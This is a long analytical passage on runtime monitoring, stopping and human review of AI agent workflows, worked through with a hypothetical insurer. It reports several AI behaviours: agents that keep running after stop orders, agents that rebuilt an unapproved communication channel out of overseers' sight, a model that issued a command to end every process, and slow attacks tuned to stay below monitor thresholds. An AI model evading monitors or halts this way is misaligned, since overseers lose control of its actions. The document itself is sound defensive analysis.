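The abstract gives the perfect TL;DR result as 240 out of 240, but the detailed results contain 120 TL;DR runs of this kind. The median delay was about 500 to 555 items for the lenient judge. For the harsher judge, it was 370 items on HelpSteer2 and 205 on TL;DR. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms low on the same anchor scores but detected the lenient judge in only 8% of HelpSteer2 streams and 40% of TL;DR streams.

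The harsh judge is a much better test of attribution than the lenient one. A lenient judge raises scores, and the monitor of live items responds only to falling scores, so it was very unlikely to attribute the change to the system. In half of the harsh-judge runs the system had declined too, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there. An insurer that got this verdict would have to repair or replace its judge and then score the recent cases again, because the verdict doesn't rule out a real decline in the system.

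The anchors also have to reveal a change in the judge before the monitor attributes it to the system. With a guard window of 50 items instead of 300, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of the 120 harsh-judge runs on HelpSteer2. In another test, Li artificially shifted the judge's scores, used only 50 anchors and scored one after every 20 items. The monitor attributed 48 of the 60 changes to the system, although all 60 came entirely from the judge.

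Li's experiments reused one stored score per item from each version of the judge, so they did not test a judge that scores the same item differently on different days. Such variation would make the starting average less certain. The "silent version bump" was a deliberate switch between two named models. It shows how the method responds to such a change, but not how often vendors make one.

The insurer could build an anchor set from old letters that underwriters had labelled. The set doesn't have to resemble daily traffic, so half of it could be bad letters, which would quickly show if a judge had begun to miss them. At Li's price of $0.00156 per call, the strong judge could read 5,000 short texts a day for $7.80, and 1,000 anchor checks would add $1.56. Paying the underwriters would cost more, because they have to label the anchors again whenever the policy on explanations changes.

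### Losses that arrive late or never

Concept drift, such as when policyholders with the same risk score begin to have more fires than before, shows up only in claims, and a liability claim can take years to arrive. The insurer also sees claims only from applicants it accepted. If the pricing agent begins to decline safe bakeries because of one old claim, the insurer will not find out that they had no further fires, and its claims record could even improve.

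Most of the monitoring doesn't have to wait for claims. For example, the insurer can determine on the same day whether sanctions screening came before binding. Xie notes that the monitored score can be something other than a later loss, such as the rate at which people correct the output or an error rate within one group of customers. Xie's article is a discussion piece without experiments, but the point holds for any rule that the insurer can check from the trace.

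Drift in pricing is harder to detect early, because no earlier signal fully replaces the losses. The insurer can shorten the wait by comparing policies at the same age. For example, it can compare the share of March's policies that had a claim in their first 60 days with the share for the previous March. This detects only changes that affect early claims.

The direct solution for declined applicants is to accept a small random share of those whom the law and the manual allow the insurer to cover, and record what happens. If the workflow declines 500 such applicants a day and the insurer accepts 1% of them anyway, it will issue 1,825 policies a year. If one in 100 of these businesses has a fire each year, the insurer will observe about 18 fires from a year's intake, enough to notice if the fire rate doubles but not if it rises by a fifth. The drawback is that the insurer takes on risks it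 believes are bad.

A cheaper option is to have underwriters decide a random sample of declined applications without seeing the agent's decision. This would reveal growing disagreement between the underwriters and the agent within weeks. But it only measures whether the agent agrees with the underwriters, and both could be wrong about which bakeries are likely to have fires.

### Many streams and small groups

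An insurer that watches every rule, trade, region and agent separately might run 200 monitors. If each raises one false alarm every 100 days, people will receive an average of two a day.

The usual correction is to divide the allowance for false alarms among the monitors. Each monitor may then have only one false alarm per 20,000 days, which raises its threshold by ln 200, or 5.3. If all 200 monitors track different properties of the same 5,000 cases, the delay in detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.6% grows from about one day to 1.4 days. Li's main monitor uses a similar correction for its 30 combinations of topic and quality measure on HelpSteer2. Because the threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of monitors, adding monitors lengthens the delay only slightly, provided that each still gets plenty of data.

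Small groups provide little data. Suppose bakeries make up 2% of applications, or 100 a day, and only their violation rate triples. The overall rate rises from 0.2% to 0.208%, a change too small for any daily count to reveal. A separate CUSUM for bakeries, with the cautious threshold and every application checked, would take about 35 days to detect it. If people instead review 50 random applications a day, they see one bakery a day on average. Even an alarm triggered by a single violation would then take an average of 167 days.

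Separate monitors are still better than one combined monitor. When a mild decline affected one topic and one quality measure in Li's tests, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates. Separate monitors missed it about half the time when the strong judge scored 20% of items, and just over a quarter of the time when it scored 30%.

The insurer can also direct more of its 50 reviews to small groups where an error would be expensive, but this slows detection elsewhere. A fault confined to one group is often severe within it. If a new lease form made the intake agent misread 5% of bakeries' applications, a CUSUM designed for a change of that size would need only about 81 applications, less than a day's worth, to detect the fault.

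### Changes slow enough to look normal

Choosing a baseline becomes difficult when agents are supposed to learn. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, that asked each other questions and remembered the replies. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed over time. Software reduced the group's behaviour at each step to a single number, and the monitor raised an alarm when that number was too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period.

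With its reference period fixed at steps 100 to 300, the monitor gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned new answers. A reference period that always covered the latest 200 steps eliminated most of them.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving a planted reply at step 400, with a probability that rose to 75%. The rolling monitor clearly detected the rise when it took ten steps, but mostly missed it when it took 800, because the monitor's limits moved along with the behaviour. During the slow rise, the other agents' accuracy gradually declined. To repeat the test 100 times, the researchers replaced the language model with a simpler program. At the strictest alarm setting, five standard deviations, the slow attack looked almost the same as no attack.

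After a permanent change, the rolling reference period eventually contains only changed behaviour, and the monitor then treats that behaviour as normal. Helm and colleagues show that CUSUM has the same weakness if it calculates its baseline from recent data. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. Their proof for rolling monitors assumes that readings are independent and stable in normal operation, which they acknowledge was not true even in their simulation.

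The insurer can avoid much of this problem because its rules are fixed. Binding a $1.2 million risk without an underwriter is a violation no matter how gradually the practice spread. Suppose violations grow by 0.5% a day, doubling in about 20 weeks. Each day's count is only about 8% above the average of the previous 30 days, far less than normal daily variation. But a CUSUM that compares every case with the original rate of 0.2% and is designed to detect a rise to 0.3% would raise an alarm after roughly ten weeks.

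The dilemma remains for behaviour without a correct value, such as the share of doubtful applications that the pricing agent refers to underwriters. The best available solution is to keep the old baseline until a named person has examined the change and approved a new one. This is slow because someone must review every legitimate improvement, but it prevents gradual changes from entering the baseline without review. Helm and colleagues also suggest running a rolling chart and a CUSUM together, since one may detect a schedule of changes that the other misses.

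Even with a fixed baseline, someone can delay detection by keeping the increase small. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) shows that monitors can detect any fixed change, but that the delay grows without bound as the change shrinks. The table is for an insurer that checks every case and uses a CUSUM that has the cautious threshold and is designed for exactly the rate shown.

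| New violation rate | Extra violations a day | Delay | Extra violations before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 20 | 1 day | About 20 |
| 0.3% | 5 | 12 days | About 60 |
| 0.21% | 0.5 | About 3 years | About 530 |

A patient attacker can therefore cause more violations before detection than a reckless one. Better statistics help little, because one extra violation every two days is very hard to distinguish from chance. It is more promising for the insurer to trace each violation it finds to its cause. It may then discover, long before the total looks unusual, that several came from the same broker or relied on the same trick.

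*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers an e-process for detecting agents that deviate from expected strategic behaviour, but the method needs a benchmark for how rational agents would act, which an insurer would have to construct. An attacker might also behave perfectly until the workflow has passed its approval tests. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows that a one-off approval cannot limit the violations that follow. If monitoring continues and approval can be withdrawn, it is possible to limit how far the total number of violations exceeds what a chosen rate would allow.

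## Stopping a run, an agent or the whole workflow

After an alarm, a workflow keeps running until a person or software intervenes. For example, the binding agent would go on issuing policies even after a monitor detected that violations had tripled. A halt is any intervention that stops an action, a run, an agent or a workflow. The table lists five kinds of halt, from narrowest to widest, with rules the insurer might set for each.

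| Halt | Typical trigger | Who may order it | Cost if mistaken | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | A gate finds a broken rule | Software | One proposal fails | The agent revises it, or a person takes over |
| Hold one case | A fact is missing, or a monitor flags the run | Software or a reviewer | One customer waits | A reviewer releases the case |
| Return an agent to human approval | The agent breaks rules more often than at baseline | The duty manager | Ten minutes of a reviewer's time per case | The head of underwriting ends the approvals |
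| Withdraw an agent's permissions | The agent acts outside its task | The duty manager, or software at preset limits | Finished files wait | The head of underwriting restores the permissions |
| Stop the workflow | Nobody knows how far a fault extends | The duty manager, or software at preset limits | About 208 applications an hour wait | The head of underwriting restarts it in stages |

If every policy needed human approval, the insurer would need more than a hundred reviewers, so most customers would wait as long as if the workflow had stopped. Approval is therefore less of a middle option than its place in the table suggests. It works better for a narrow group, such as the 100 bakeries a day, whose files two reviewers could read.

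Withdrawing the binding agent's right to issue policies usually disrupts less work than stopping the whole workflow. The other agents keep reading forms, gathering data and calculating premiums, and the files wait at the last stage. But if the fault is in an earlier stage, it may affect every waiting file, and the insurer has to process them all again.

It makes sense to let more people stop the workflow than restart it. An unnecessary stop delays customers, most of whom can wait, but a premature restart repeats the fault. Written limits for when to stop also help, because employees may hesitate if they have to justify every stop afterwards.

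### Four levels of containment in MI9

Wang, Singhal and colleagues, in *MI9*, propose a similar ladder for single agents. Most of them work on model risk at the bank Barclays. Their system has four levels:

1. The agent keeps working, but the system records more of its behaviour and a person checks high-risk decisions.
2. The agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
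3. The agent loses some of its tools or gets read-only versions.
4. The agent moves to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but simulated replies.

A controller chooses the level from several signals, including broken rules and drift, and responds more strongly to agents with more autonomy. If it restricts an agent, it may also have to restrict any agents that agent started, because they could otherwise continue the forbidden work. Killing an agent is a last resort because it may leave a task half finished. For example, if the insurer killed its binding agent after it issued a policy but before it sent the documents, the bakery would have cover without knowing it.

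The fourth level lets investigators watch a suspect agent without risk to customers, but somebody has to process the real cases elsewhere. Otherwise, a bakery whose application went to an isolated agent would get no insurance.

In an evaluation on 1,033 scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but blocked 57.8% of attempts. Two comparison systems, which combined existing monitoring tools with a policy engine, blocked 11.6% and 2.0%. If MI9 blocked the same share of the insurer's baseline of ten violations a day, about four a day would still take effect.

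These figures are weak evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the scenarios and the agents' behaviour, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them. MI9's rules don't use a language model, but its results may partly reflect Gemini's predictions of what such a system would do. The comparison systems also lacked the records of agents' goals and plans that MI9 received. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs validation in live use. They report no separate results for the four levels, so an insurer can't use the evaluation to choose a level.

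### What keeps running after the order to stop

Suppose a faulty update at noon makes the sanctions service return "no match" for every name. The gate finds a recent, clear result for each applicant, so the binding agent proceeds. At 2 p.m. an employee tests the service with a name on the lists, gets "no match", and the duty manager orders the workflow to stop. The workflow has issued 380 policies since the update. If each run takes six minutes, about 20 more runs are in progress.

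New applications can wait in the queue. Runs that have not reached binding can pause, but they must resume from the sanctions search, because their files already contain a false result.

Requests that an agent has already sent are harder to stop. The binding agent may have asked the policy-issuing tool for a policy a moment before 2 p.m., and ending the agent's program doesn't recall that request. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested how six widely used agent frameworks, the software packages with which developers build agents, handle such cases. They included LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Khan set four conditions for a proper stop:

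- While a run waits for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
- An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, no action happens twice.
- Once the caller learns that a run has stopped, nothing more from that run takes effect.

None of the six frameworks met all four. Five of them can pause an action for approval, but the pause doesn't stop other actions started in the same step. If the binding agent asked an underwriter to approve a $1.2 million policy and, in the same step, told another tool to take the first payment, the payment would still go through, and the underwriter could then refuse a bakery that had already paid.

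In Khan's tests with live models, such an action got through in 215 of 1,200 runs, and in every run where the model proposed the two actions together. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the gap did no harm, but instructions an attacker had planted in the agent's input could reliably trigger it. Khan also found actions that took effect after a framework had reported a run as cancelled or timed out.

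After a timeout, the agent often can't tell whether its request succeeded, a problem *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes for cloud operations. If the agent tries again, the bakery may get two policies. To prevent this, each request needs an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, and the policy-issuing system has to store it with the result. The system can then answer a repeated request with the existing policy number. A log on the agent's side isn't enough, because the agent may have lost contact before it could record the result.

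Retries can also outlast the stop. A retry scheduled for 2:05 p.m. may issue a policy five minutes after everyone believes the workflow has stopped. Any agent that the binding agent has started can also keep running unless the stop reaches it too. These agents may not comply if they are only told to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) found that compliance depended on the model and was weaker in the middle of a task than before it began. To be certain that the agents stop, the insurer has to end their programs and revoke their credentials.

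Stopping actions at the tool that causes the effect is more reliable. The insurer's policy-issuing tool already requires a signed permission for each policy, so from 2 p.m. it could refuse every permission signed earlier, while the authorisation service signs no new ones. This blocks late requests, called agents and queued retries. Khan's SoundGate, an external gate built on this principle, stopped every violation that the tests had found and added about a millisecond to each change. As with the gates discussed earlier, the guarantee covers only actions that pass through it.

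### Stopping only the affected work

Stopping a whole workflow also interrupts healthy work, so it would be useful to halt only the runs that a fault has reached. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) does this with a record of which agent has read which data. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the software traces it forward to every task that used it, then pauses those tasks or withdraws their permissions.

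One test used a smart-home service in which a planning agent wrote a schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule and controlled a lamp, while a separate agent operated other devices without reading it. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. Blocking the planning agent's output at that point did not prevent the faulty lamp commands, which averaged 13. Blocking all device commands stopped the faulty ones but also stopped the unaffected agent. Airlock let no faulty lamp command through and preserved all ten of the unaffected agent's commands.

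Simply shutting down the assistant's team did equally well on both counts. In one mode, Airlock withdrew only the assistant's permission to use the lamp. The assistant could still answer questions, but its answers drew on the bad schedule. Zhan and colleagues report that, across their wider tests, Airlock kept 68 to 96 percentage points more of the healthy work than other methods that let no faulty actions through. These results assume that the alert correctly identifies where the fault began.

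Selective stopping would not help the insurer at 2 p.m., because every run since noon used the faulty sanctions service. If the fault instead affected a single company register, the insurer could use its traces to hold only the applications that relied on that register.

The smart-home tests also showed that most of the harm an alert could still prevent would come from actions that no agent had yet requested. Across Zhan and colleagues' workflow tests, agents had requested only one of 76 preventable actions when a late alert arrived, so clearing a queue of pending requests would have missed nearly all of them.

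### Why a bound policy cannot simply be rolled back

A checkpoint is a stored copy of a run's state at a particular step, and a rollback returns the run to that state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which the agent may be unable to reverse. The 20 unfinished runs can easily return to the point before the sanctions search, but the scoring service may already have some applicants' data.

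Restoring the files of the other 380 applicants would not cancel their insurance. The insurer should first screen these applicants again with a working service. If 378 pass, it can leave their policies in place and record the late check, but it then has to deal with the two who are on a sanctions list.

Database engineers have a method for work that they can't simply reverse. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed it in 1987 under the name "saga". As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides a long transaction into small ones, and pairs each with a compensating action that undoes its effects as far as possible. For the insurer, the pairs might look like this:

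| Action | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve $850,000 of the postcode's limit | Release the reservation | Another applicant has already received a refusal |
| Issue the policy | Cancel it | A claim from the time when cover was in force |
| Send the documents | Send a correction | The landlord has already relied on them |
| Take the first payment | Refund it | The customer went without the money |

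The software normally runs the compensating actions in reverse order. The order matters for the postcode cap. If the insurer released the reservation before the cancellation took effect, it could bind another $850,000 while the first policy was still in force.

Cancelling an insurance policy usually ends cover only from a certain date. If an insured building burns down at 1 p.m., an insurer that cancels at 3 p.m. may still face a claim. The contract or the law may also require notice, which leaves the insurer exposed to claims for longer. A customer who dropped an old policy because the new one had arrived may not be able to get the old one back.

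A refund is a second payment and does not erase the first. It may be illegal if the applicant is on a sanctions list, since the law can require a firm to freeze the money instead of returning it. *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore treats compensation as a new action that needs its own authorisation. The insurer should give that authority to someone other than the binding agent, whose permissions it has just withdrawn.

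Compensation can also go wrong if a language model has to work out what to undo. SagaLLM, an earlier system, uses prompts to find the details that a compensating action needs, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* warns that the model may invent them. It is safer for the policy-issuing tool to store the policy number, payment reference and matching cancellation request when it acts. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

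The insurer can work out before launch which actions it can reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes three classes of action: compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable. Non-compensable actions need explicit authorisation. Issuing an insurance policy is only partially compensable, which is a reason to put the strictest gate immediately before it.

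The Model Context Protocol lets tools carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that the protocol's specification warns against trusting labels from an untrusted source. An outside scoring tool might be labeled read-only and still keep every file it receives.

### Alarms that stop a single run

A run is much easier to correct before it reaches binding, so researchers have tried to detect failures while a run is still in progress. Dubey decided which runs to repair using the automatic checks of totals and required calls described earlier.

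In the experiment, software returned each of 55 runs that had gone wrong to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there. Dubey repeated this three times for each type of instruction. Rerunning the remaining steps without any new instruction recovered 16% of the runs. Telling the agent which check it had failed and asking it to check its work recovered 45%. Also giving it the check's findings, which included the correct total in about half the cases, recovered 36%.

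Only the 45% result clearly beat a plain rerun after Dubey corrected for testing five instructions, so the best wording remains uncertain. Across all 120 runs in the experiment, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and did not damage any correct run.

The checks raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs that Dubey collected afterwards. That is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, or roughly 230 false stops a day at the insurer. This might be acceptable if a false stop only repeated a few steps. If each one sent a file to a person, the insurer would need more than four times its present reviewing capacity.

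Dubey also tested alarms based on the agent's behaviour, such as repeated steps, in 25 runs with injected faults. Retrying worked only when the agent had drifted from its goal, and then in four of five runs. When a tool was broken, a retry gave the same broken result. The alarms still saved time, since agents stuck in a loop were stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

These behavioural alarms need recalibration when the agent changes. One that Dubey calibrated on runs by Qwen 2.5 raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs by Llama 3.1. An insurer that changed its model and kept the old settings could stop most of its healthy runs. The alarms may also come too late. In a separate collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first sign of failure.

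### A statistical test at every step

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, address the problem of false stops directly. Their method starts with a verifier, a model that scores a run after each step. A low score at one step may mean little, so the method asks how well the whole sequence of scores fits earlier failures:

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

Here S₁ to Sₜ are the scores so far, p₀ is their probability density in runs that fail, and p₁ is their density in runs that succeed. If M is 5, this sequence of scores is five times as likely in a run that fails as in one that succeeds. The software stops the run when M exceeds a threshold.

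Nobody knows p₀ and p₁ exactly, so the method estimates their ratio from past runs with known outcomes. To set the threshold, it takes a separate set of successful runs, records the highest M each one reached, and chooses a value that few of them exceeded. Because the threshold is based on each run's highest M, the limit on false stops holds however many steps a run takes.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. The table gives results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, with false stops limited to 40%.

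| Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores without adjustment | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a theoretical threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier's scores with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

Among the methods that stayed within the limit, E-valuator caught the most failures. But a limit of 40% is useful mainly when failures are common and stopping a run causes little disruption. At the insurer's baseline, a monitor with the HotpotQA rates would stop about eight of the ten daily violations and about 1,550 healthy cases. With a stricter limit, it would stop fewer healthy cases but also fewer violations.

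Stopping early can also lower the number of correct answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator cut token use by 16%, but overall accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. That trade might suit a company that spends heavily on computing, but the insurer would gain little, since a wrongly abandoned application costs more than a few model calls.

With the paper's settings, the insurer would need at least 765 confirmed successful runs just to set the threshold that limits false stops to 1%. Its reviewers could collect those in about 16 days, but they would find only one or two violations in that time, far too few to estimate what failing runs look like. The insurer would have to add old violations or plant new ones, and the test might then miss failures of other kinds.

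### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its staff could not quickly stop a faulty program. The system was conventional software, but like a workflow of AI agents, it consisted of programs that passed work along and acted before anyone read it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

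In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers of SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that activated it. Power Peg was originally able to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that made this possible and did not retest the function.

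On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. For each one, the server kept sending orders to the market even after the exchanges had filled the customer's order. In about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake.

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending 97 e-mails to a group of employees with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, or used them afterwards to find the fault.

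Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so an employee had to remember them. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but SMARS had none.

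Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if the earlier version still works with the rest of the system.

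The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the events. It also noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The insurer could easily build such a control. If the workflow issued more policies than it had received applications, software would withdraw the right to bind without waiting for a diagnosis. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

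### Pausing and restoring a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a slower, more deliberate halt. OpenAI paused access to a model designed to work alone for long periods after observing unwanted behaviour during limited internal use that its earlier tests had missed.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. The user can resume the session after reviewing what happened.

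OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The safeguards were deliberately cautious at first, and OpenAI has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often.

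This is OpenAI's account of its own system, and it gives no figures for how many situations were replayed, what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught or how often it paused harmless work. The severity ratings should also be treated with some caution, because one of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. Replays are also an imperfect test because, as OpenAI notes, the model may not attempt the same action again.

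The insurer couldn't copy the arrangement for resuming work, because no user follows each application. It would have to name someone to examine paused runs, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the number of policies sold.

That person also has to confirm that the cause is gone. After OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through the unapproved channel that METR reported, OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the shared software repository the agents had used. Zhan and colleagues recount that newly started agents built another channel within two days.

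The insurer can test the faulty sanctions service directly by submitting names that are on the lists and confirming that the service finds every one. It can then reopen the workflow for a small share of applications and have people review them. Even if 50 reviews on the first day found no violations, the violation rate could still be as high as about 5.8%, so the insurer should keep submitting listed names automatically after the restart. If it had done this every ten minutes from the beginning, it could have stopped the workflow by 12:10 p.m., after about 30 policies instead of 380.

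## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

People can oversee the insurer's workflow in four ways. They can approve every case before it takes effect, decide only the cases that a gate or an agent escalates to them, audit a random sample afterwards, or study the workflow's overall statistics and rules instead of individual files. Companies call all four "human oversight", but each method finds different faults.

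| Form of review | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | An error visible in that file, in time to prevent harm | Problems that appear only across several cases |
| Review of escalated cases | Errors in cases that already look unusual | Errors that make a case look ordinary |
| Random audit afterwards | Any kind of error, including kinds nobody expected | Most individual violations |
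| Supervision of the whole workflow | Drift, exceeded totals and badly written rules | A single wrong case |

The intake agent recorded the bakery's insured value as $120,000 instead of $1.2 million. Someone approving every case could catch the error before the cover is bound, but only by comparing the record with the form. An underwriter who decides escalated cases would never receive the file, because $120,000 doesn't trigger escalation. A random audit of 50 cases has a 1% chance of including it, and by then the cover is in force. A supervisor would notice only if the agent dropped zeros in enough cases to shift the average insured value.

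Each of the two $600,000 applications for the same premises looks fine to the person approving it, but a supervisor who lists new policies by address could find the pair quickly.

### What 50 random reviews can show

If a share r of all cases breaks a rule, the chance that n random reviews include at least one violation is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At the baseline violation rate of 0.2%, 50 reviews a day have a 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of finding at least one violation, although about ten happen every day. For a 95% chance of finding one, reviewers need about 1,500 reviews, which take a month.

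A day with 50 clean reviews rules out, at 95% confidence, only violation rates above about 5.8%, or 290 violations a day. At that rate, all 50 reviews would still come out clean about one day in 20. Thirty clean days in a row would lower the limit to about 0.2%. The cautious CUSUM took 66 days to detect a tripling of violations because 50 reviews a day provide so little data.

The number of reviews matters far more than the share of cases they cover. Fifty reviews out of 50,000 cases would give practically the same limits, so a company that says it reviews 1% of its cases discloses little unless it also gives the number of reviews.

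All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise half, the daily chance of finding one falls to about 4.9%, and 50 clean reviews exclude only rates above about 11.6%.

### Sending reviewers where the risk is

The insurer can find more violations by directing its reviewers to suspicious cases. Suppose a risk score flags 500 cases a day, and these contain six of the ten violations, roughly what the ledger method described earlier would achieve. Then 1.2% of the flagged cases break a rule, compared with about 0.09% of the other 4,500.

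Suppose a new fault appears that the score wasn't built to detect. A company register changes its format, and in 100 cases a day the data-gathering agent screens a business's trading name instead of its legal owner. These files look ordinary, so the score flags none of them. The table compares three ways to use the 50 reviews. In the mixed plan, the random reviews are drawn from unflagged cases.

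| Daily reviews | Chance of finding a baseline violation that day | Baseline violations found in 30 days | Average wait to find the new fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 9.5% | 3 | 1.6 days |
| 40 flagged, 10 random | 40% | 15 | 5 days |
| 50 flagged | 47% | 18 | Never |

If the insurer replaced its last ten random reviews with targeted ones, it would find three more violations a month, but its reviewers would never see the new fault. That seems a bad trade. The blind spot can also last, since the insurer will keep sending reviewers to the same kinds of cases if it retrains its score only on violations that targeted reviews have found.

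Random reviews are also necessary for estimating the overall rate. Violations in 1.2% of flagged cases don't mean that 1.2% of all cases break a rule. The insurer has to weight the two groups by size:

overall rate = 0.1 × rate among flagged cases + 0.9 × rate among unflagged cases

After a month of the mixed plan, the reviewers have read 300 unflagged cases. Even if all 300 were clean, the violation rate among unflagged cases could still be as high as about 1%, or 45 violations a day. The mixed plan finds many more violations than random review does, but it gives a looser upper limit on how many go undetected.

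### How well people check a machine's work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept wrong output, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the machine also missed. For example, an underwriter makes an error of commission by accepting an unjustified sprinkler discount, and an error of omission by never asking about a lawsuit that the automated summary left out.

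Wrong suggestions from an AI can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

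Other studies found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The three that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence, and all four studies without the bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully. That can't fully explain the mammogram result, since radiologists are experts at reading mammograms, although presumably no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

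A low rate of harm can also mean that the model is rarely wrong, rather than that the reviewers are careful. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that in a trial of AI-assisted pathology, accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). But the model's prediction was wrong only 120 times. Twelve observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. If all 12 were among those 120, the pathologists made this error about 10% of the time when the model was wrong, still far less often than the mammogram readers.

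Deciding before seeing the machine's answer may help reviewers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made their own identification before seeing an AI recommendation. The rate of switching to wrong AI advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment differs from the medical ones in too many ways to attribute these rates to this order alone, and it measured only errors of commission.

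The effort required to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. If an underwriter can approve a file with one click but has to write a page of reasons to decline it, the insurer should expect too many approvals.

Well-designed AI assistance can improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking debt cases that courts may decide without a defence from the borrower. The tool cites the evidence for each legal requirement. With it, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time they spent per requirement fell by over 25%. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance the lender had written off and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. The task resembles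 an underwriter's work of checking documents against requirements, so it is probably a better guide for the insurer than mammogram reading.

None of these studies tested reviewers on errors as rare as the violations in the insurer's files. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the mammogram cases and 2.3% of the pathology observations, whereas a reviewer who reads 50 random applications a day encounters a violation about once every two weeks of work. It is probably harder to stay alert for violations that rare.

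### What users of a coding agent approve

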